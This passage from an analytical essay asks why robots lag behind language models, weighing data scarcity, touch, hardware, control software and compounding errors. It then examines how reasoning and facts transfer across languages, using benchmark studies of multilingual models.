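Starting with imitation makes this practice much easier. A policy that moves at random may never hit a nail and so never earn a reward to learn from. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot needed 50 hours to learn hammering, even with rewards for intermediate steps. With 25 human demonstrations, it needed about six hours.

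Rebuilding a particular scene also reduces the range of conditions that randomisation has to cover. *ConCent* did this on a small scale with its single demonstration. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a commercial version from SceniX, a simulation company that joined World Labs in July. The announcement promotes the product without testing it.

The comparison with language models is weakest where the physics is uncertain. A program can check an arithmetic answer exactly, but a simulator may reward a movement that would fail in reality. A scan of a kitchen can show where a towel is lying without showing how it will crumple. In the 2017 experiment, the robot learned an awkward grip on the hammer, partly because the simulator modeled friction imperfectly.

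Vedder also says that OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra on first-person human video and teleoperation data. If this is true, it settles whether Astra had robot data, which is otherwise unknown. But the only source he cites there is Robocurve's test, which measured Astra's performance and did not examine its training data.

### Missing experience or missing facts?

Humanoids learned to walk with general reinforcement learning methods once simulators gave them enough practice. This success supports the knowledge bottleneck less than it first seems to, because a simulator generates experience from physical laws that people wrote down, so the practice contained few new facts about the world. OpenAI's robot hand trained on 13,000 years of simulated experience generated from the laws of motion, a model of the hand and cube, and a list of ranges for randomizing the simulation. That description is tiny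 compared with the practice it generated, and a better learner might have needed far less practice to make use of it.

AlphaGo Zero learned from a similarly compact description, the rules of Go. In language, a grammar book could serve the same purpose if developers used it to generate practice text. The descriptions used in robotics, however, include some recorded experience. Akkaya and colleagues adjusted their simulated hand to match measurements of the real one, and Figure rewarded its virtual robots for walking like people. SONIC, an NVIDIA controller for humanoid movement, learned in simulation to copy 100 million frames of human motion capture.

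Robots lacked experience of walking, but a short description was enough to generate it in simulation. Nobody has yet written a description of cloth or food accurate enough to do the same. Such a description may exist, or their behaviour may depend on so many details that recordings are the most efficient way to capture it.

Changing the learner while keeping the simulator fixed would help separate these explanations. If a new method reached the same success on physical robots with a hundredth of the practice, most of the original practice would have been making up for a weak algorithm. In a small example, Seo and colleagues trained robots to walk within 15 minutes despite strong pushes every one to three seconds, while PPO struggled under the same conditions. But they compared training time, not the amount of simulated experience, and PPO might have caught up with longer training.

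Another test would give a general model the robot's dimensions and masses but no training in the simulator. The model could still use the simulator to try out plans before moving. If it succeeded, a lack of facts had been the main obstacle. If it failed where a policy trained in the same simulator succeeded, the facts were not enough, and the model needed either training or a better way to use the facts and the simulator.

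Researchers could also train policies on increasing amounts of simulation, with and without real recordings, using the same method throughout. If the recordings eventually made no difference, the simulator already contained everything the task required. If they kept helping no matter how much the policy practiced in simulation, they would contain facts the simulator lacked. Correcting one simulated property at a time, such as the friction of a peg or the stiffness of a towel, would then show which facts were missing.

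## Other explanations for the lag in robotics

Robots could lag behind chatbots even if they had all the data they needed. For example, their hands might be too crude, or the software between the model and the motors might limit performance. Each such cause is a confounder, and most can be checked separately from the supply of data.

### Touch and dexterity

In a September 2025 blog post, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that humanoids can't learn to use their hands well because nobody records the data this requires. Companies such as Figure and Tesla train robots on video of people's hands, but video doesn't record touch.

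He starts with speech recognition, image labelling and language models, where learning from huge datasets succeeded. In all three, he says, engineers first converted the raw signal into a form that preserves what matters to people. Speech recognition software, for example, usually splits the microphone signal into short frames and frequency bands before learning starts, a technique that grew out of sending voices over telephone lines. People had long experience of recording sound, pictures and writing, but they have no comparable way to capture, store or play back touch.

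Human dexterity depends heavily on touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. She needs seven seconds normally and four times as long when her fingertips are numbed. Touch therefore helps a great deal, but she still lit the match with numb fingertips, and more practice that way might have made her faster.

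If robots are held back by a lack of touch recordings, the bottleneck is still knowledge, but more video would not remove it. Brooks also claims that robots and people use different algorithms. Most robot policies go directly from what the robot senses to its next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it doesn't make humanoids.

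Robots have managed more without touch than Brooks's argument suggests. LeRobot's *Unfolding Robotics* describes arms that fold clothes using only camera images and joint positions. This is weak evidence against his argument, because folding cloth takes little force and tolerates errors of a centimetre or more. Opening a lock with a key is harder. Rivière and Denain describe a Physical Intelligence robot that did this at about a fifth of human speed, although it may have worked only with the locks it had trained on. Vision can also replace touch when something visibly bends or moves under force. A roboticist told Scientific American about a robot that spreads peanut butter and judges the force by watching the knife bend, which worked much better than the roboticist had expected.

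*The Missing Touch* (2026) tested whether robot operators produce better training data when they have a sense of touch. Operators steered a robot through a task that involved rolling a peg, with or without a device that let them feel the pattern of contact. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of *π*₀.₅ on each set of demonstrations and tested each copy until it had succeeded 12 times. The copy trained on demonstrations made with touch needed 13 attempts, and the other needed 19. If touch made no difference, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in nine. The first copy was also faster and more consistent. Both copies started from the same model, so the result suggests touch helped by improving the demonstrations.

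### A person at the controls

Teleoperation tests whether a robot's hardware is good enough for a task. If a person can do the task through the same arm, gripper and cameras, something other than the hardware must be causing a policy's failures.

PhAIL, a public leaderboard for robot policies, ran this comparison on a common warehouse job, moving items one at a time from one open box to another. The robot had 30 seconds per item. ACT learned the job from scratch, while the other three policies were pretrained VLAs that PhAIL fine-tuned on its own recordings.

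| Who or what moved the items | Items per hour | Share of items moved |
|---|---|---|
| Person, by hand | 1,331 | 100% |
| Person, steering the robot | 330 | 100% |
| *π*₀.₅ | 64 | 48.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 47.7% |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% |

People were four times slower when they operated the robot than when they used their own hands, and the best policy was five times slower than the human operators. The robot's body and controls can explain the fourfold slowdown, but not why the policy left work unfinished, because the operators moved every item.

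*Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) found a similar slowdown. Picking up a pen took 7 seconds by hand and 31 seconds through the best control system, and people succeeded in all 40 trials either way. Speed also depended on the controls, with towel folding taking 157 seconds on that system and 234 seconds on a virtual-reality system.

An operator's failure, however, does not prove that the robot is incapable. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) presents a control system that its developers say lets people handle objects in a robot's hand as skilfully as in their own, which earlier systems did not allow. The operator's skill also does not set an upper limit on what the robot can do. In *SAPS* (2026), people who shared control of a physical robot with a VLA succeeded more often than people who steered it alone.

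Teleoperation also can't separate knowledge from algorithms, because the operator brings a human brain and decades of experience with objects. The operator may also have a better view than the robot. PhAIL's announcement does not say whether its operators looked through the robot's cameras or directly at the boxes. When the outside camera was placed where one box hid the other, GR00T's completion rate fell by 22 percentage points. *π*₀.₅ handled the same view much better, so the camera's position does not fully explain GR00T's drop.

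PhAIL also found signs of a data shortage. The policies did best with wooden spoons, which had 340 minutes of demonstrations, and worst with scissors and batteries, which had 160 and 134. Across the four kinds of object, the correlation between demonstration time and items per hour was 0.96. But four is a very small sample, and spoons may be easier to grip. Knowing how fast human operators were with each object when they steered the robot would help settle this. If they were also twice as fast with spoons as with scissors, most of the difference would come from the objects.

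On an easy task, a trained policy can do almost as well as a human operator. In *Teleopit* (2026), an operator steered a humanoid to put a bottle in a box and succeeded in 96 of 100 trials. Two policies trained on those 96 successes completed the same task in 18 and 19 of 20 trials. Whatever held back the policies in PhAIL's tests therefore does not affect every task equally.

### The software between model and robot

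Under direct control, poor software between the model and the robot can make a capable model look clumsy.

Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that the evaluation company Robocurve tested this by having Astra use physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then added tools, developed with OpenAI's coding software Codex, that let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands without waiting for a new model response each time. With the same number of model calls as before, Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts, took a median of 4 minutes, and cost $13 per attempt instead of $164.

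The model's parameters had not changed, so the original controls must have kept it from using some of its ability. An observer who saw only the first ten attempts might have concluded that Astra lacked physical skill or needed robot data. The result covers just one task, but chance alone would produce such a large difference in success only about one time in 30.

Better software can also add knowledge without changing the model. In *ρ Robotics Harness Optimization*, a single coding agent succeeded on 30% of a set of held-out tasks. An automated search that repeatedly revised the control code raised this to 70% with the same model and tools. The search did its trial and error before the final test, and the finished code kept what had worked, so the system benefited from practice even though the model learned nothing. People can add their own knowledge this way too. The Decoder describes a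 study in which language models that wrote robot control code failed without human-designed building blocks.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's July tests, which compared several ways of controlling the same robots. The researchers concluded that a model's score depended as much on the robot's body and the controls as on the model. For example, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote programs that balanced a simulated four-legged robot about as well as the strongest Claude models' programs, but did much worse when they set the motor commands themselves. The models also did better when they could direct a pretrained robot policy, but the controls don't fully explain that improvement, because the policy supplied skills that the models lacked.

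Laurente-Ticong also reports on a benchmark that Artificial Analysis released in November. It shows how the controls can favour one skill over another. Nine language models wrote code to operate a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands, while a separate controller kept it balanced. All nine earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but in 90 dishwasher trials they put only five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot squeezed the box with its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers. The models had help with balance but apparently none with grasping. Having a person steer the same virtual hands would show whether the hands could do the job.

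### Thinking speed and model size

A robot that starts to fall can't take ten seconds to respond, as a chatbot can, so developers keep most robot policies small enough to respond in real time. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints takes about 83 commands a second. The language models they tested took 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce each command, even without reasoning first, which is at least 200 times too slow.

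A model can be too large for a robot even when speed is not a problem. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* notes that Astra is far too large to run on board a robot, so a robot that relied on it would probably still need a smaller model in case the internet connection failed. Robots may therefore be unable to use the most capable models, regardless of how much knowledge those models have.

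Pausing a simulation while the model thinks removes the time pressure. Berman and colleagues paused theirs when models controlled the joints directly, and also let models write control programs, which needed no pauses. No model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position by either method, so slow thinking was not the only obstacle. Astra also failed more than three-quarters of its RoboDojo trials with robot arms, even though these were paused while it thought.

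ScaleVLA provides a rough test of whether model size explains the lag. In unfamiliar simulated kitchens, its 552-billion-parameter backbone succeeded about 1.2 times as often as the best smaller one. Smaller models evidently perform worse, but this result gives no reason to think size alone could explain a fivefold difference between a policy and an operator.

Slow movement is also less of a handicap than it looks. Rivière and Denain find that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but a robot can work 20 hours a day, and a household may not mind if the laundry takes all afternoon. They think the main bottleneck is transfer to new objects, places and tasks. Some of the slowness may come from the training data, because a policy that imitates a teleoperator learns from movements that are already several times slower than those of a person doing the task directly.

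### Small errors in long tasks

Physical chores often consist of many steps, and a single mistake can ruin the whole job. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing *n* steps is

*P* = *p*ⁿ

A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time would finish a 20-step task about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95% per step, it would finish only 36% of the time. To finish the whole task 99% of the time, it would need to succeed at about 99.95% of steps, or fail only once in 2,000. A small failure rate at each step can therefore make robots seem far behind when they are judged by finished chores.

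A robot that can retry failed steps is much more likely to finish the task. If it notices every failure and can try the step once more with the same 99% chance of success, it fails a step only when both attempts fail, which happens once in 10,000 steps. Its chance of completing all 20 steps then rises from 82% to 99.8%. Retrying works after a missed grasp but not after the robot breaks a plate. Errors in text are usually easier to recover from, since a reader can reject a bad paragraph and ask for another.

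Robots can be highly reliable at short, repeated jobs. Rivière and Denain report that a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate, and that warehouse robots pick and move items with over 99% reliability. But if each step of a 20-step chore had a 99.4% chance of success, the chore would still go wrong about one time in nine.

Errors compound over a long task, but that doesn't explain why they occur. Missing data, a weak learning method or a poor gripper could each lower a step's success rate to 95%. Comparing robots with people one step at a time removes the effect of task length. In PhAIL's tests, the robot repeated the same short movement, yet *π*₀.₅ needed help about every four minutes, or once for every four items it moved. The number of steps was evidently not its only problem.

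### Slow testing and late investment

Robotics may also have progressed slowly because each experiment takes a long time. The abstract of the *RoboDojo* benchmark paper describes real-world testing as costly, time-consuming and difficult to reproduce. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 430 trials of each policy to distinguish a 90% success rate from a 95% one. At four minutes a trial, that is 29 hours of robot time per policy, not counting the time to put everything back between trials. By contrast, a developer can test a language model on thousands of questions in parallel.

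Robocurve says in its profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that the field of robot evaluation "barely exists". Robocurve sells such evaluations, so it has a reason to stress the shortage. If slow testing were the main obstacle, policies should do well in simulation, where tests are much cheaper. But the leading specialised policy completed only about 19% of RoboDojo's simulated trials when Astra was tested.

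Robotics research began decades before the large investments it now attracts. Brooks dates computer-controlled handling of objects to 1961, when Heinrich Ernst at MIT got a robot arm to stack blocks. Fortune (2025) reports that investors valued Figure at $39 billion in September 2025, five years after OpenAI had closed its first robotics team. Funding also mostly affects robotics through the other causes of the lag, because it pays for recordings, equipment and tests. More funding would therefore speed up robotics under nearly any explanation.

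The cost of robots may limit their use more than their ability does. At a robotics conference in November, ChinaTalk found top-of-the-line robot hands on sale for $50,000 each. A year earlier, a roboticist had told the publication that solving the "generalized robot brain" would be only about 20% of the way to having any real impact. A shortage of affordable hands could keep robots out of homes even if a control policy could already do the chores.

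### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but hard to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec explained the lag through evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these abilities so thoroughly that people use them without noticing how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is much newer. It feels difficult because humans are not very good at it, so a machine has less to match. On this account, robotics lags because robots have to match the most highly developed parts of the human brain.

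The main objection to the paradox is that it summarises what had proved difficult for computers by the 1980s but does not reliably predict what will be difficult next. Vision is ancient, but computers learned to label photographs well in the 2010s. Walking is far older than using keys, but robots learned to walk well first. A defender could reply that using a key draws on older abilities such as grasping, but almost any task draws on some ancient ability, so the theory could then explain either result.

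Researchers could test the evolutionary explanation more fairly by taking tasks that robots have not yet tried, ranking them by evolutionary age, and then recording the order in which robots learn them. Even if the ranking predicted that order, it would not show what robots lack, because evolution may have given people built-in knowledge about moving a body, a better way of learning to move one, or both.

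### How much the checks can explain

The robot's body and manual controls account for the largest measured share of the lag. In PhAIL's test, people using their own hands were about 20 times faster than the best policy running the robot, and four times faster than people steering it. On a logarithmic scale, that fourfold difference is a little under half of the total gap in speed. The body and controls explain none of the difference in how many items were moved.

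Control software ranks second. It made Astra four times faster and doubled its successes, though only on one task. The benefit may also be smaller for learned policies, which don't have to wait for a language model between movements. Touch ranks third. It probably helps on a task that depends on contact, though this is uncertain. Thinking speed and model size rank next. They rule out some ways of controlling a walking robot, but robot arms still fail often even when the simulation waits for the model to finish thinking.

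Compounding errors rank lower as an explanation because they magnify a weakness that must have another cause. Slow testing, late investment and evolutionary history rank last because none of the checks here measures how much of the lag they explain.

In PhAIL's test, an operator was still five times as fast as the best policy on the same robot. The operator's better view may explain some of the difference. The rest reflects what the operator knows and how well they use it, and the policy could be lacking in either.

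## Reasoning and facts across languages

Languages are a cleaner test of scarce data than robots are, because researchers can ask one model the same questions in German and in Hebrew, with no gripper, camera or control software involved. If the model does consistently worse in Hebrew, the cause must be the language or the translation of the questions.

In cross-lingual transfer, a model learns a skill or fact in one language and uses it in another. Several studies have concluded that reasoning transfers well between languages but facts transfer poorly. If that is right, a model could reason in a language with little text but would often fail to recall facts it had read only in other languages.

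### The transfer score

The transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the source language that the model also answers correctly in the target language:

transfer score = correct in both languages / correct in the source language

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 logic puzzles in German and 76 of those 80 in Hebrew. Its transfer score for reasoning is 76/80, or 95%. On 100 questions about German television, it gets 50 right in German and 30 of those 50 right in Hebrew, so its transfer score for facts is 60%. Questions it gets wrong in German don't count, because it has no correct answer to carry over.

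Lucky guesses raise the score. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, correct for this using *g*, the chance of guessing right:

corrected score = (score − *g*)/(1 − *g*)

If both invented tests had four options per question, *g* would be 0.25. The reasoning score would fall from 95% to 93%, but the fact score would fall from 60% to 47%.

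### Reasoning in other languages

To test reasoning without recall, Hu and colleagues generated multiple-choice questions about arithmetic, rearranging words and simple logic. One logic question says that Alex is Aurora Vale and that everything that is Aurora Vale is Omicron Delta, so the correct answer is that Alex is Omicron Delta. Because the names are invented, knowing facts about the world doesn't help. The researchers fine-tuned four models of about 7 billion parameters on such questions in English and tested them in nine other languages. In seven of the nine, the corrected transfer score was often above 90%.

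The exceptions were mostly languages that a model knew poorly. Llama 2, for example, did badly in Arabic and Hebrew. Models given extra training in Hebrew scored above 95% in that language, so the original models were limited mainly by their knowledge of the language rather than by their reasoning.

Hu and colleagues also used StrategyQA, whose questions each depend on several facts. Transfer was best when they supplied all the facts with the question, and fell as they left more out.

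The models are old and the puzzles are easy. The models had probably seen arithmetic in all ten languages during pretraining, so the English fine-tuning may have taught them the format of the test more than the skill. They did poorly before fine-tuning, but that could have been because they lacked the skill or because they didn't know the format.

*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (Yong et al., 2025) reports a harder test. It studied s1, a family of models made by fine-tuning the multilingual Qwen2.5 on 1,000 worked solutions in English so that it would reason at length before answering. On MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems in 11 languages, the 14-billion-parameter s1 averaged 81%, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5. Accuracy rose from 68% to 83% in French and from 40% to 57% in Swahili, although the fine-tuning included no worked solutions in either language.

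By default, s1 reasoned mostly in English. It would quote a phrase from the question, then work out its meaning in English. The researchers also forced it to reason in other languages, which separates the effect of the question's language from the effect of the reasoning language. When the question and the reasoning were both in English, s1 solved 94.4% of the problems.

| Language | English question, reasoning in this language | Question in this language, English reasoning | Both in this language |
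|---|---|---|---|
| French | 94.8% | 88.4% | 88.0% |
| Thai | 94.8% | 89.2% | 86.4% |
| Telugu | 84.0% | 60.0% | 54.4% |
| Swahili | 84.0% | 59.6% | 44.4% |

Reasoning in Swahili about an English question lowered the model's score by about 10 percentage points, while reasoning in English about a Swahili question lowered it by about 35. The model could evidently do most of the maths in Swahili but often misunderstood Swahili questions. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 78% in Swahili and 76% in Telugu, so the problems were mostly answerable in those languages.

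Reasoning can also get worse when developers train a model too heavily in other languages. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen was trained on 800,000 examples in English and Chinese. Its 14-billion-parameter version scored 22% in both Swahili and Telugu, while Qwen2.5 had scored 40% and 51%. Yong and colleagues think the training made the model lose some of its knowledge of those languages. *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer* (Bajpai and Chakraborty, 2025) tested two smaller DeepSeek models and found that the benefit of longer reasoning varied widely between languages. The models' first reasoning steps were also less consistent from one attempt to the next in low-resource languages.

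Longer reasoning helped little on questions that depended more on knowledge. In Yong and colleagues' tests, raising the limit on s1's reasoning from 500 to 8,000 tokens increased its accuracy by 11.5 points in science and maths but lowered it by 2 points in medicine. With the higher limit, s1 also did worse on questions about food customs, even in English.

### Facts from a single Wikipedia

To test whether a model transfers facts between languages, researchers need facts that it learned in only one. For *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. The German Wikipedia, for example, had an article on Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German, but the other 11 had none. They wrote 384 questions from such articles, translated each into the other 11 languages, and had people check the translations.

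GPT-4o had the highest transfer score, 67.0%, followed by Gemini 2.0 Pro with 65.0%. Small open models scored between 17% and 40%. Gemini's score varied widely by language pair, from 100% for German facts in Indonesian to 23.5% for Portuguese facts in Japanese. Indonesian is unrelated to German but uses the same alphabet.

To find out where the failures came from, Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly helpful prompts:

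| What the prompt included | Transfer score |
|---|---|
| The question only | 62.3% |
| The name of the source language | 70.0% |
| The source language and the article's title | 75.8% |
| The relevant passage, in the source language | 96.0% |

The last result shows that Gemini could nearly always understand the question and express the answer, so its main difficulty was recalling the fact. The name of the source language gives away very little, yet it helped Gemini recall some of the answers it had missed, which means the model had stored them. The title is weaker evidence because it can reveal the answer, as it would for the question about Brad Pitt.

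A fact missing from the Hebrew Wikipedia may still appear elsewhere in Hebrew, so ECLeKTic could overstate transfer. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) avoids this problem by removing the relevant people and things from a model's Persian training text. The model then correctly answered in Persian 39.9% of the questions it had answered correctly in English. Guessing alone would have given about 26%, so the score corrected for guessing is only about 19%.

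### How far the gap has narrowed

Newer models do better on ECLeKTic. The 2025 scores below are from Goldman and colleagues and the 2026 scores from Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*

| Tested in 2025 | Transfer score | Tested in 2026 | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | Gemini 3 Flash | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 65.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0% |
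| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.3% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.8% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% |

The best score rose from 67% to 78%, so the share of facts that failed to transfer fell by a third. The two teams used different models to judge the answers, so small differences between the years mean little. The tests don't cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

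A score below 100% does not always mean that language is a barrier. Suppose a model's answers vary, and it gets a question right half the time in German and half the time in Hebrew. It is equally good in both, but half of its correct German answers will be paired with a wrong Hebrew one, giving a transfer score of 50%. If its chance of success varied evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions and was always the same in both languages, the score would be 67%, exactly what GPT-4o got. (That is the average squared chance, 1/3, divided by the average chance, 1/2.)

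Bajpai and colleagues therefore asked each question ten times in every language and fitted a line,

*t* = *ms*

where *s* is how often the model is right in the source language and *t* is how often it is right in the target languages. The slope *m* is their Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score, and a value of 1 means no language gap. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models show the difference. The larger model had a transfer score of 61%, against 53.5% for the smaller one, but both had a HAT score of about 0.82. The larger model knew more facts in the source language and was no better at carrying them over. A HAT score of 0.82 still leaves a real gap, since a question the model always got right in the source language would come out wrong in about one of every five or six attempts elsewhere.

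They find clear progress over time by this measure too. They consider transfer nearly solved on a corrected version of MGSM and on MMLU-ProX-Lite, a test in 29 languages that requires academic knowledge as well as reasoning. The MMLU-ProX-Lite result is hard to reconcile with the claim that facts don't transfer, but a model can learn facts like the boiling point of water separately in every major language, so it may never have to transfer them. The facts that fail to transfer are mostly rare, so some of the apparent difference between reasoning and facts may come from how common the material is.

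Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, argue that unstable answers explain most of the gap. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded. It reliably gave the right year, 1992, in Hindi, while its answers in other languages were scattered around roughly the same year. Averaging over ten answers made responses in the source and target languages nearly indistinguishable for about 90% of ECLeKTic questions. Combining answers also raised the transfer scores of the models they tested, including GPT-5, by up to 12 points.

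This suggests that the models have often stored the fact but recall it less confidently in another language. The 90% figure is probably too high, though, because it relies on an automatic measure of how similar the answers are. Years scattered around 1992 could also be sensible guesses about when an Indian organisation was founded.

### Shared concepts inside the model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each transforming the numbers it receives from the one before. Interpretability researchers, who study these computations, have proposed that multilingual models work in three stages. Early layers turn words in a particular language into concepts, middle layers process those concepts in a form that many languages share, and late layers turn the result into words in the output language.

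*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) followed this sequence in a small Llama model as it completed antonyms and translated words such as "flower". Tracing shows where the shared patterns appear, but not whether the model's output depends on them. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) points to stronger evidence from concept patching, in which researchers copy a concept's internal representation from a prompt in one language into a prompt in another. If the model then produces the copied concept in the second language, the representation must work in both.

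The stages are consistent with the difference between reasoning and facts. Hu and colleagues gave Llama 2 the same questions in different languages and compared its internal activity. The activity was more similar across languages for reasoning questions than for factual ones, especially in layers 6 to 25 of its 32.

Researchers disagree about how clearly the stages are separated. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found that most features specific to one language were in the middle to late layers of a small Llama model, with no similar concentration in the early layers. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) concludes that they are represented "Everywhere". Researchers also dispute whether the shared form is really English, since the middle layers' representations often resemble English words.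 But the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a study in which a shared space formed even though English did not dominate the training data.

Under this account, a model can store a fact and still fail to retrieve it. For example, a model might be trained on text about a Serbian monastery only in Cyrillic, then be asked about the monastery in English. Its early layers have to connect the English spelling to the concept formed from the Serbian text. If they fail, the middle layers receive a vague or wrong concept, and the model does not retrieve the stored fact. Arithmetic avoids this problem because numbers and the word "plus" appear constantly in training text in every major language.

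Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested the role of spelling with five open reasoning models. After adjusting for question difficulty, each model's overall ability and its reading comprehension in the question's language, they found that accuracy was 12 to 13 percentage points higher when the question used the same script as the source language. With the same adjustments, it made no significant difference whether the two languages were related, or even the same.

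They then began the model's reasoning with the name in its original spelling. In the three models whose results they list, this closed about a quarter of the gap between questions that crossed scripts and those that did not. Connecting the spellings is therefore only part of the problem.

### Storing the same fact twice

A model may also store what it learns in each language separately. To measure this, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models from scratch on two languages and added 2,048 invented facts, such as that Cultramive is a company selling silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, worded differently each time. They then fitted the model's accuracy in language A to

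accuracy = *α* + *β*ₐ*N*ₐ + *β*ᵦ*N*ᵦ

where *N*ₐ and *N*ᵦ are the number of times the fact appeared in languages A and B. The ratio *β*ᵦ/*β*ₐ is the value of seeing a fact once in the other language, compared with seeing it once in the language of the question. It works like effective data, with exposures to a fact as the unit.

For English and Arabic, the ratio averaged over both directions was 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters, meaning that a thousand appearances of a fact in one language were worth about nine in the other. In a model with 7 billion parameters, they were worth 59. Training on both languages made the small model slightly better at predicting English text, so it shared something between the languages, but hardly any facts.

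In the most revealing experiment, researchers gave two copies of English separate sets of tokens, so the model had no direct sign that "bicycle" in one was the same word as "bicycle" in the other. Even with 7 billion parameters, the model shared no measurable knowledge between the copies. Translation errors and differences in grammar or culture can't explain this, because both copies used the same kind of English.

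Replacing each Arabic word with an English equivalent from a dictionary before training raised the ratio from 0.9% to 12.6%. This supports the algorithm claim, since the fact was already in the training data and representing the text differently made it more useful. But the dictionary also added human knowledge about which words correspond, so a better learner alone doesn't explain the gain.

These ratios measure something different from the 78% on ECLeKTic, so they can't be compared directly, even though they look far worse. A model learns the most from the first few dozen appearances of a fact, so transfer equivalent to 59 appearances could be enough for it to answer a question. Commercial models also train on far more text, including pages that mix languages or give foreign names in their original spelling, which may help connect the languages.

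### Other reasons for wrong answers

The main results can't be explained by the marks a model can lose for giving a correct answer in the wrong language. MGSM answers are numbers, and Gaber and colleagues used multiple choice, as did Hu and colleagues. ECLeKTic uses another model to judge free-form answers. Piratla and colleagues found that their judge made slightly more mistakes outside English, so they also analysed questions whose answer was a year, which a program could check exactly.

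Translation is harder to rule out. A rare name may have no settled spelling in another script, so even a careful translation can leave the reader unsure who or what the name refers to. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for some of their 12 to 13 points. The experiment with two copies of English avoids this problem, but it used only small models and invented facts.

No one has done a comparable experiment for reasoning. Researchers could invent an arithmetic operation, explain it only in English documents, and test it in Arabic, using the same ratio that Gaber and colleagues used for facts. If the operation transferred much better than an invented fact with the same number of appearances, that would be good evidence that skills cross languages more easily than facts do. If it transferred no better, earlier results would mostly reflect how often models had been trained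 to reason in each language.

Comprehension remains the largest problem in languages with little text. Gemini's 96% score when given the passage covers 12 languages that are all well represented online. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave five models the same evidence in English and in 16 other languages, including Ayacucho Quechua, and scored how closely the words of their answers matched the correct ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest English score, 0.489, but its score was on average 0.101 lower in the other languages, a loss of about a fifth. The loss was generally larger in languages with less digital text. Sonnet 5's prompt contained the necessary facts, so most of that loss probably came from difficulty reading the languages.

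## Teaching models languages with little text

A model that struggles to read Quechua lacks knowledge of the language's words, its endings and how speakers combine them. Linguists have recorded much of this for thousands of languages in dictionaries and grammar books, so researchers can put the missing knowledge in a prompt and measure what a model does with it. Nobody can yet do the same with tactile knowledge, such as how a wet towel feels.

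### Reading is easier than writing

The strongest models can now answer exam questions in some low-resource languages almost as well as in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists results on Global-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 42 languages, as a percentage of each model's English score. In Yoruba, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 98.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 96.3%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 87.0%. These are the developer's own figures, and they leave out up to 1.7% of the questions, which is more than Fable's 1.5-point shortfall in Yoruba.

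Translation shows a larger gap. *M-GATE* (2026) tests translation in a range of languages, including some with very little text online, such as Fijian and Guarani. The table gives normalised scores on its harder items.

| Language | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Tigrinya | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Guarani | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
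| Kinyarwanda | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Quechua | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Fijian | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

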